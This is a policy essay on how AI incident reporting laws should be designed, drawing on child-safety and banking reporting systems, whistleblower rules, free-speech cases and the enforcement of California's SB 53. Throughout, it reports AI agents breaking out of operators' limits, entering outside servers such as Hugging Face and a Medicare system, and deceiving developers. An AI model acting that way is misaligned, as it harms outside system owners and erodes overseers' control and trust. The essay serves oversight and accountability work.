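Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) interviewed 66 people, including police officers and platform employees, for the Stanford Internet Observatory's *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*. They concluded that platforms are "incentivized to overreport". If a platform finds an explicit picture of someone who could be 17 or 22, it risks little by reporting the picture, but failing to report it could break the law if the person is 17. One employee put the possible fine at $300,000. An employee of a platform that was new to the system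 told the researchers it was best to over-report, but asked them whether that was right.

The CyberTipline received 36.2 million reports in 2023. NCMEC considered only 49% of the previous year's reports actionable. The others lacked essential information or contained widely shared images that many people had already reported. Some contained memes, which are technically illegal but which people share as jokes or in outrage. The reporting form has a box for memes, but some platforms don't tick it, so an officer may obtain a search warrant only to find a meme. A single detective can be responsible for 2,000 reports a year.

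Reports can be hard to sort as well as numerous. Two reports of a single uploaded image can look the same to an officer even when only one would lead to a child who is being abused. One investigation that began with a single image ended in five arrests. The police therefore can't safely discard every report that looks minor, and an AI authority would have the same difficulty with a report of a few odd lines in an activity log.

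AI companies have since added to the volume of reports. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports in 2025, of which NCMEC labelled more than 4.5 million as only "informational". More than 10% of the industry's reports didn't contain enough information to locate the offence. Amazon AI Services sent more than 1.1 million reports with no actionable information about an offender or victim. More than half of the reports from xAI and the chatbot company Character Technologies also lacked a usable location.

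Amazon scanned training data for copies of known abuse images. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* reports that Amazon said it deliberately set the scan to catch too much, which produced a high percentage of false matches. Amazon also ticked a box marked "Generative AI" on its reports. For six months, newspapers and politicians mistook this for evidence of a surge in AI-generated abuse images. None of Amazon's 380,000 reports from the first half of 2025 concerned an AI-generated image.

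Amazon replied that it had used a separate channel to avoid diluting its other reports, and that it lacked the details needed to make these reports actionable because the data came from third parties (Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*). The separate channel was sensible, but the reports omitted even the files and their digital fingerprints, which Amazon must have had to find a match. NCMEC says reports from Amazon AI Services and xAI improved significantly in early 2026, so at least some of the poor quality was avoidable.

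A surge in reports can also mean that a law is working. In 2024 Congress extended the reporting duty to child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children. Reports of trafficking rose by 323% the next year, and NCMEC believes that they now give a more realistic picture of the crime. Some companies may also report nothing while others send many reports. Telegram, which did not search for abuse material, sent no reports in 2023. US law requires companies to report what they know about, but not to search for it.

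### Banks that cry wolf

Banks must report transactions that they suspect of money laundering. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models how this requirement can go wrong. In the model, the government fines a bank for failing to report a transaction that later proves to be laundering, but never for reporting an innocent customer. A short report can't convey everything the bank knows, so investigators rely heavily on whether the bank filed one.

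Suppose, for example, that 100 of 1,000 transfers are laundering, and the bank's checks correctly classify 80% of the laundering transfers and 80% of the legitimate ones. If the bank reports only the transfers that look suspicious, it sends 260 reports, and 80 of them (31%) concern laundering. If it reports all 1,000, that share falls to 10%, which is what investigators would expect to find by choosing transfers at random.

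The 740 transfers that look innocent include 20 cases of laundering, or 2.7%. If a report costs the bank $100 and investigators would uncover a tenth of unreported laundering, the bank saves money by reporting all 740 once the fine exceeds $37,000. This is the same calculation as the developer's, with q at 2.7%, d at 10% and C at $100. In Takáts's model, raising fines from zero increases prosecutions at first, because the bank starts to check its customers. Raising them too far reduces prosecutions, because the reports no longer help investigators choose which transfers to examine.

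American data fit this pattern. Fines by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, for failing to report suspicious activity grew from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports banks filed grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering fell after peaking in 1999. FinCEN complained that banks were filing reports whether or not the conduct was suspicious. But these are national totals for a few years, and the attacks of September 2001 changed what investigators worked on during that time. Takáts concedes that the evidence is scattered.

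Italian evidence is more encouraging. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks' reports before and after inspections. Inspections led banks to report more, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This may be because inspectors can criticise pointless reports as well as missing ones, whereas fines for failing to report only push banks to report more.

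### Why AI incidents are different

The CyberTipline and the banking rules mostly make companies report what their users and customers have done. A bank loses little by telling the government about a suspicious transfer, but a developer that reports an escaped agent gives the government evidence against itself and may have to reveal how its systems work. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incidents involving AI agents, warns that fear of exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting. A developer would have less to lose by reporting a customer who misused its model, so a duty to report customers would be more likely to lead to over-reporting.

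There are also few frontier developers. If ten of them each sent a report every day, the authority would receive 3,650 a year, less than the load of two busy CyberTipline detectives. Each AI report would probably take longer to assess, but a modest team of engineers could sort that many.

Automation could change this. A developer whose monitoring software sent every alert straight to the authority could produce a flood of reports like Amazon's within days and still miss many incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. An incident law should therefore require an employee to read each alert before the company sends it on.

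### Lighter forms, separate tiers and combined reports

Takáts recommends lower fines, a fee for each report, and a period without fines for banks that report well. These remedies suit a system with too many reports. Charging a developer for reporting would raise C, which makes no sense if the main danger is too few reports.

A lower reporting threshold with a shorter form suits AI better. If the law covered every case in which an agent broke out of its operator's limits, lawyers would have much less room to dispute whether an event was reportable, and q would be close to 1 for an event like the attack on Hugging Face. A one-page form would reduce the staff time needed to report, but it would not reduce the harm to a developer from admitting the failure. A broader duty would also give the authority more minor events to sort.

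Separate reporting tiers would help with the sorting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines near misses as events that could have caused harm but did not. Other high-risk industries track these systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for doing so in AI. A law could require a prompt individual report when an agent enters an outsider's system or hurts someone, and a monthly summary of failures that the developer contained. The developer would then promptly report an agent that broke into another company's server, but would include an attempt blocked by a firewall in the monthly summary.

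There is a good case for sending the two tiers to different offices. Wei and Heim examined nine industries, including aviation and nuclear power, and found that a single system rarely works for both learning and punishment, because companies that fear a fine won't volunteer information. The US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers, and one study estimated that its reporting systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. That success may not apply to AI, because such collisions are seldom anyone's fault, while an agent's escape may well be the developer's. In healthcare, Dixon and Frase found that voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. Near-miss reports should therefore be compulsory too, with lower penalties for leaving something out.

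*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) also proposes a reward for reporting. Only developers that contribute safety information would receive what the others report about risks. This would offset part of the burden of reporting, but a company could gain access by sending in trivia unless someone checked the quality of its contributions.

A law must also specify how to count repeated failures. For the messages that OpenAI's agents left on the German wiki, one report with the dates, the model version, the number of messages and the worst examples would be far more useful than a separate report on each message. NCMEC already lets platforms report memes in batches once it has confirmed that they are not actionable. A company could hide a serious event in a batch, so each new kind of failure should require its own entry.

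Combined reports are useful only if they contain the right facts. The CyberTipline requires automated reports to include little more than the incident's type, date and time, which is how Amazon could send so many empty reports. An AI form should require separate answers on whether the event happened in a test or in public use, whether the model reached an outside system, and whether the danger has ended. A single box marked "loss of control" would likely cause the same kind of confusion as the "Generative AI" box.

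The authority should also publish guidance on which answers matter most. Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* explains that NCMEC hesitates to give platforms such guidance because a court has treated NCMEC as part of the government. Its guidance could therefore turn a platform's voluntary search of users' files into a government search, which generally needs a warrant. A developer's report about its own model should rarely raise that problem.

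### Protecting companies that report in good faith

If an honest report can lead to a fine or a lawsuit, a company's lawyers will look for reasons not to file it. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests offering liability protection or credit with regulators to firms that disclose near misses. *Beyond Predictable Paths* points to the EU's aviation rules, which combine compulsory and voluntary reporting and remove identifying details. The rules also follow a principle called "just culture", under which authorities and employers do not punish honest mistakes but can still act on gross negligence.

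The objection to protecting developers that report incidents is that it can also shield the negligence that caused them. A developer could skip a week of security work before a dangerous test, report the resulting breach the next morning and claim immunity. Its competitors would learn that they could save money by reporting breaches promptly instead of securing their tests. The comparison with aviation is also weaker than it looks, because just culture mainly protects pilots and other staff. A company has more control than a pilot over spending on prevention, so its claim to protection is weaker.

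The authority could keep most of the benefit with a narrow protection, promising not to use a near-miss report as evidence for a penalty while remaining free to act on evidence from other sources. The promise would not cover harm to outsiders, a knowingly false report, or a second incident caused by a fault the company had left unrepaired. California already exempts reasonable, good-faith statements from its ban on false or misleading ones. The exemption protects a company that makes an honest mistake, but not one whose accurate report reveals a failure.

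Legal protection alone may also be too weak to make a company report. Suppose a report costs a developer $200,000, of which $150,000 is legal exposure. Complete protection would reduce C to $50,000, which is still more than the $30,000 expected cost of silence in the original example. If a clearer duty also raised q to 0.9, the expected cost of silence would be $90,000 and the company would report.

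### Under-reporting is the likelier error for now

Under California's law, most of the values in the formula favour not reporting. The definition is narrow, so q is low for most worrying events. The maximum fine is small for a large developer, and nobody routinely checks for missing reports. Confidentiality makes reporting somewhat less risky, but the state can still pass a report to other agencies. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on AI agents that break their limits, finds that nearly every incident in its record appears to fall outside California's definition. It also describes a dataset from the research group Transluce that moved the earliest known agent activity from May back to March, and possibly to November 2025, which shows that companies had not disclosed every incident. The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois are unlikely to change this much, because those states use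 almost the same definition as California.

Reporting in the EU is harder to predict. Fines there are large enough to make companies report defensively, especially because they can't be sure which events count. Tax Justice Network's *Know your red flags* (2025) links a sharp rise in banks' suspicious-transaction reports to broader duties and to record fines against major financial institutions. The first large fine for an unreported AI incident could have a similar effect.

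A backlog that delayed urgent cases, or a large share of reports that were duplicates or lacked basic facts, would be better evidence of over-reporting than a high number of reports, which could reflect many real incidents. To measure under-reporting, an authority could compare its files with incidents that outsiders had found independently. If researchers found 20 reportable incidents in a year and the authority had received reports of five of them, companies would have reported a quarter of that sample. The share for all incidents would probably be lower, because companies have the most reason to report what outsiders are likely to discover.

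Inspectors could get a better estimate by checking a random sample of developers' logs. If they repeatedly found that developers had reported nearly everything, while the authority's staff could not keep up, over-reporting would be the bigger problem. Raising the threshold, or even charging Takáts's reporting fee, would then make sense.

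## Who may raise the alarm, what is published and who enforces

A photographer who finds her picture on a stranger's blog can send the host a notice that puts its legal protection at risk. Website owners have no comparable tool when they find AI agents breaking into their servers. They can write to the developer they suspect or use California's public portal, but the state's emergency office doesn't have to review reports from the public, and developers don't have to reply.

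The EU goes slightly further by letting two groups raise concerns with the AI Office, though the website owner belongs to neither. Article 89 of the AI Act lets companies that build products on a general-purpose model complain to the Office about the model's provider. Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can send the Office a formal alert about a risk.

### A notice that the developer must answer

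Suppose a university administrator finds that automated visitors copied files from a server overnight. She has the times, the internet addresses they connected from and a list of the files. A useful law would let her send these to the developer in a notice, with her contact details and her reasons for suspecting an AI agent. The developer would have to confirm receipt, search its logs, and tell her by a deadline whether the agents were its own and what they did. If it decided it did not have to report the event, it would tell her which part of the legal definition the event did not meet. The authority would get copies of her notice and the developer's reply.

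The hardest part is knowing whom to notify. A web address usually identifies the company that hosts a copied picture, but the university may find only a cloud provider with thousands of customers in its logs. The authority could solve this by forwarding the notice to every frontier developer. If there were ten developers and 200 such notices a year, they would run 2,000 searches, nearly all of which would find nothing. That workload is manageable if the duty covers only notices with times and addresses that software can look up.

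A notice would also start the deadline on a date that the company could not easily contest. In the RubyGems dispute, OpenAI said it could not confirm the researchers' allegations. A duty to answer would have required it to state which records it had checked.

Some notices would be mistaken or malicious, and the DSA's remedy of warning and then suspending repeat offenders would carry over.

The DSA gives priority to notices from organisations with trusted-flagger status. A similar status for AI reporting would help if complaints from ordinary chatbot users made serious ones hard to find. It could also give approved security researchers a secure channel for describing unrepaired flaws and a right to discuss the developer's findings. The authority should grant the status, not the developer, because researchers who depend on a developer for access have a reason not to annoy it. METR and Redwood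 needed OpenAI's permission to investigate the Hugging Face attack and accepted limits on what they could examine.

Medicine has long relied on reports from both companies and outsiders. In the United States, drug manufacturers must report harmful side effects, and doctors and patients may report them too. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues drew on 21 studies of American reporting systems to recommend a similar mix for AI. Developers would have to report a narrow set of severe events, and users and other companies could report anything else. The developer has the agent's logs and the victim has the damaged server, so each has evidence that the other lacks. But people can report only what they recognise, and while a patient knows that she has a rash, a server's owner may not realise that a visitor was an AI agent.

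### What employees can report

When an incident leaves no trace outside the company, only insiders can reveal it. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, California protects any employee who tells a government agency about what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law, including a failure to report a critical safety incident. Employees responsible for handling the risk of such incidents can also report a serious danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief the board every quarter.

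The protection does not extend to contractors or outside evaluators, although developers often hire them to look for dangerous flaws. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, a hundredth of the maximum for other violations of SB 53. LawAI calls this meagre, but acknowledges that the threat of a lawsuit may deter companies more. A dismissed employee can sue for damages, and the rules on the burden of proof favour the employee.

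The narrow definition of an incident limits what whistleblowers can complain about as well as what companies must report. Suppose an OpenAI engineer had wanted to alert the state to the Medicare breach in August 2026. She could not have complained about a missing SB 53 report, because on the known facts the law did not require one. She might have argued that the intrusion broke another law, such as one against unauthorised computer access, but few people would risk their career on that argument.

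Another difficulty is that reports are confidential, so an employee may not know whether the company has already filed one. LawAI expects that developers will be encouraged to tell staff about reports to prevent unnecessary trips to the Attorney General, but the law could instead require developers to tell staff.

New York's lawmakers removed whistleblower protection from the RAISE Act, but LawAI describes the state's general whistleblower law as broader than California's. New York's law covers contractors and reports of some dangers that aren't illegal. The EU's whistleblower directive also protects whistleblowers' family members, which LawAI considers important in the San Francisco area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI.

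### What the public can see

California, New York and Illinois keep incident reports confidential and publish only an anonymised annual summary. Gailmard and colleagues' comparison of 11 reporting systems shows that California handles data breaches quite differently. The table shows four of those systems.

| System | Who reports | Legal protection for the reporter | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
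| Side effects of drugs | Manufacturers must; doctors and patients may | Doctors who report voluntarily | A public database |
| Aviation safety problems | Voluntary | Protection from lawsuits and from penalties by the aviation regulator | Anonymised reports |
| Near collisions in the air | Pilots and air traffic controllers must | Limited | Summaries |
| Data breaches affecting Californians | The organisation that suffered the breach must | None | The reports |

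California publicly lists a shop that loses its customers' passwords, but not an AI developer whose model deceived it. Pilots who report mistakes get anonymity because a candid report could end their careers. An AI developer is more like the shop than a pilot, so the case for publishing its serious incidents is stronger than the case for publishing pilots' mistakes.

Annual totals are the easiest figures to publish, but readers can easily misinterpret them. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran or what it counted as a loss of control. A company spokesman replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge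 that every major AI lab has identified, according to Barmann's (2026) *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. He may be right, but nobody can check until the other labs publish counts based on the same definition.

Gailmard and colleagues warn that readers can't judge the size of a risk from incident counts without such base rates. Hours of agent use would be a reasonable denominator. If one developer has 12 incidents in 40 million agent-hours and another has three in 2 million, the second developer's incident rate is five times the first's. The hours would need to be counted separately for each setting, because an agent that sorts e-mail is much less dangerous than one that practises cyberattacks with its safeguards off.

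Developers should also publish what share of this activity they check, because otherwise a company could look more dangerous just for checking more. A company that reviews a random tenth of its agents' runs and finds eight incidents has probably had about 80. A competitor that reviews every run and finds 20 has a better record, although its published total is higher.

The public record should also include events that a company or authority judged not reportable. For an event like the Hugging Face attack, two or three lines could give the date, the type of event and the part of the legal definition it did not meet. Such entries would show whether companies and officials were reading the law narrowly, and would help small developers that later faced similar events.

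A database of individual incidents would be more useful than totals, because outsiders could compare each entry with a victim's account. Researchers used the DSA's database in this way to catch platforms contradicting themselves. An example closer to safety is RADAR, a medical research partnership that began in 1998. It found harmful reactions to cancer drugs and other medicines that clinical trials and routine reporting had missed.

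The strongest argument for secrecy is that a detailed description of how an agent escaped could help someone repeat the attack. It might also reveal how a company trains or tests its models. Software security offers a workable answer to the first concern: fix a flaw before publishing it. An AI incident database could list the date, model, setting and type of harm within weeks, then add the method once the affected companies had fixed the flaw. Trade secrets can justify withholding a training technique for longer, but they rarely justify hiding that an agent entered someone else's server.

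### How free-speech law limits compulsory reports

The US Constitution limits when governments can compel people or companies to speak, and a court has already blocked part of a platform transparency law on those grounds. California's AB 587, enacted in 2022, required large social media companies to report to the Attorney General twice a year. The reports had to state whether and how a company's rules defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how many posts it had flagged in each. The penalty was up to $15,000 per violation per day. X sued, and in September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ordered a preliminary injunction against these requirements.

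The outcome depended on the kind of speech involved. Courts generally accept laws that make a business disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information in its commercial speech. Judge Smith (2024), in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, reasoned that AB 587 went further because it made companies reveal their opinions on disputed political questions, such as whether a post about election fraud is misinformation. Because the reports were also not advertisements and the companies had no economic motive for writing them, the court applied strict scrutiny, under which the state must show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. AB 587 probably failed because a less intrusive law could have informed users, for instance by requiring a company to disclose whether it moderated a category without having to define it.

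The court did not decide whether California could require platforms to publish their terms and describe how they enforce them if the law named no particular categories of content. Smith noted that appeals courts had upheld more neutral disclosure rules in other states.

Later rulings in New York favoured the state. In June 2026 its highest court concluded that a law on "hateful conduct" did not force platforms to adopt the state's definition of the term, so it probably did not violate the First Amendment, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Online Hate Speech Law Clears First Amendment Hurdle* (2026). In August a federal judge dismissed X's challenge to another New York law, which makes platforms disclose how they deal with hate speech and disinformation. He found that the law required platforms only "to speak truthfully about their offerings", according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses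 Musk’s X Suit Against New York Law on Hate-Speech, Disinformation* (2026). His finding is hard to reconcile with the Ninth Circuit's view of AB 587, but that court's decisions don't bind judges in New York.

Two appeals courts disagreed about whether Texas and Florida rules requiring platforms to explain individual removals were too burdensome, and the Supreme Court has not settled the matter. Sylvain (2026), in *Transparency as a Regulatory Duty*, sees strong indications that the Court would strike the rules down. A US law modelled on the DSA's statements of reasons would therefore be legally risky.

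A requirement to report AI incidents should be easier to defend in court than AB 587, because a developer that reports that its agent entered a hospital's server at 3 a.m. and copied two files takes no side in a political dispute. But a developer could still use two of the arguments that worked against AB 587: an incident report is not an advertisement, and no company has a commercial reason to write one.

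Confidentiality offers only limited help, because the court's main concern was what companies had to say. AB 587's reports also went to a public official, and the court still asked "transparency into what?" A confidential filing avoids the public backlash that can push a company to change its policies, which makes the duty easier to defend as narrow. The wording of the form may matter more, because asking whether an event "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" calls for a judgement on which experts disagree, while questions about dates, systems and actions call for facts. No court appears to have ruled on this yet.

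### Which violations an authority can prove

An authority that depends on companies for information will find some violations much easier to prove than others.

| Violation | What the authority must show | Evidence from outside the company |
|---|---|---|
| One late or missing incident report | The event met the definition, and the company knew of it by a certain date | A dated notice from a victim or researcher |
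| Systemic failure to detect or contain incidents | The company persistently monitored too little or ignored warnings | Very little, apart from incidents that outsiders happen to find |
| False or incomplete report | The report conflicts with another record | Victims' logs, public statements and earlier filings |
| Failure to follow a published safety framework | The company promised a step and did not take it | The framework and the documents released with the model |

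Germany's experience under the NetzDG fits this pattern, since its regulator fined Facebook for incomplete figures but apparently never fined Twitter for systemic failure.

SB 53 sets the same maximum penalty, $1 million, whether a large developer misses a report, makes a materially false statement or breaks its own framework. If courts impose similar amounts for each, a company that has missed the deadline by a week would have little to lose by staying silent. A better penalty for lateness would grow with time. At $20,000 a day, it would be $200,000 after ten days and reach $1 million after 50. False reports should carry much larger penalties than late ones, since an authority with few inspectors has to rely on what companies tell it. Systemic failure deserves the highest penalty because it can cause many incidents, but a high maximum is of little use unless the authority can examine the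 company's logs.

### The Midas Project's complaints against OpenAI

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. This is the part of the law that outsiders can check most easily, and the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has tested it.

The Midas Project's first complaint, in February 2026, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model. The group said OpenAI's framework required them because the company had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as "high". OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and admitted that it had no definitive test for such independence, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s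 claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

The September complaint is stronger because it depends less on interpretation. In May, OpenAI had published a new framework, saying it would assign each new model one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the documents released with GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra did not mention the tiers. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under an older framework, which it described as the foundation of its approach. According to the Midas Project, the older framework does not cover loss of control, the danger that had become most obvious over the summer.

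OpenAI could still have a defence if it assigned the tiers internally but did not publish them. The Attorney General could settle whether it assigned them by asking for a single document, so this case is much simpler than one about whether an agent deceived its developer.

No authority had publicly ruled on either complaint by early December 2026. In February the Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. That is normal practice, but the public can't tell whether officials rejected the first complaint, are still considering it or never examined it. Under the DSA's complaint rules, the Midas Project would at least have received an answer from a platform.

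Strict enforcement of these promises also encourages companies to make vaguer ones. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, points out that companies choose their own rules and need only keep to them. If only precise promises can lead to fines, lawyers will prefer vague ones. A regulator could prevent this by setting minimum contents for every framework.

### Powers, staff and access

On 16 November 2026 California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. On its opening page, the complaint cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older and broader than SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant monitoring while knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The state is asking for civil penalties and a court order. Under these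 laws it can pursue the case without having to settle whether the attack was a critical safety incident, but it must still prove its allegations.

Even an official with legal powers can struggle to get information. California Attorney General Bonta served a subpoena at the end of September, when his office was also monitoring other AI companies' compliance (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. If the state's account is right, a law requiring companies to keep logs and show them to inspectors would be more useful than a larger fine.

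California's emergency office is in a weaker position than the state's Attorney General. LawAI finds that the emergency office has no clear power to make companies change their behaviour. The Attorney General, however, has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger involves no violation of the law. LawAI also finds that both offices need access to specialists who can judge AI risks. In New York, DIGIT can write regulations and collect money from large developers, and the state's Attorney General has a dedicated unit, but neither will enforce the RAISE Act until January 2027.

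The EU has the strongest formal powers. The Commission can demand documents, fine a provider that supplies misleading information, and test a model itself with help from independent experts. But the AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people to exercise these powers.

Money is also a problem. Gailmard and colleagues report that the US government's AI safety institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024. That would have paid for less than three weeks of OpenAI's review of its agents' past activity. Governments can't match such a review, but they don't need to. An authority could draw a few hundred agent runs at random, have engineers or university researchers read the logs, and compare their findings with the developer's reports. New York could pay for this from the fees it collects from large developers.
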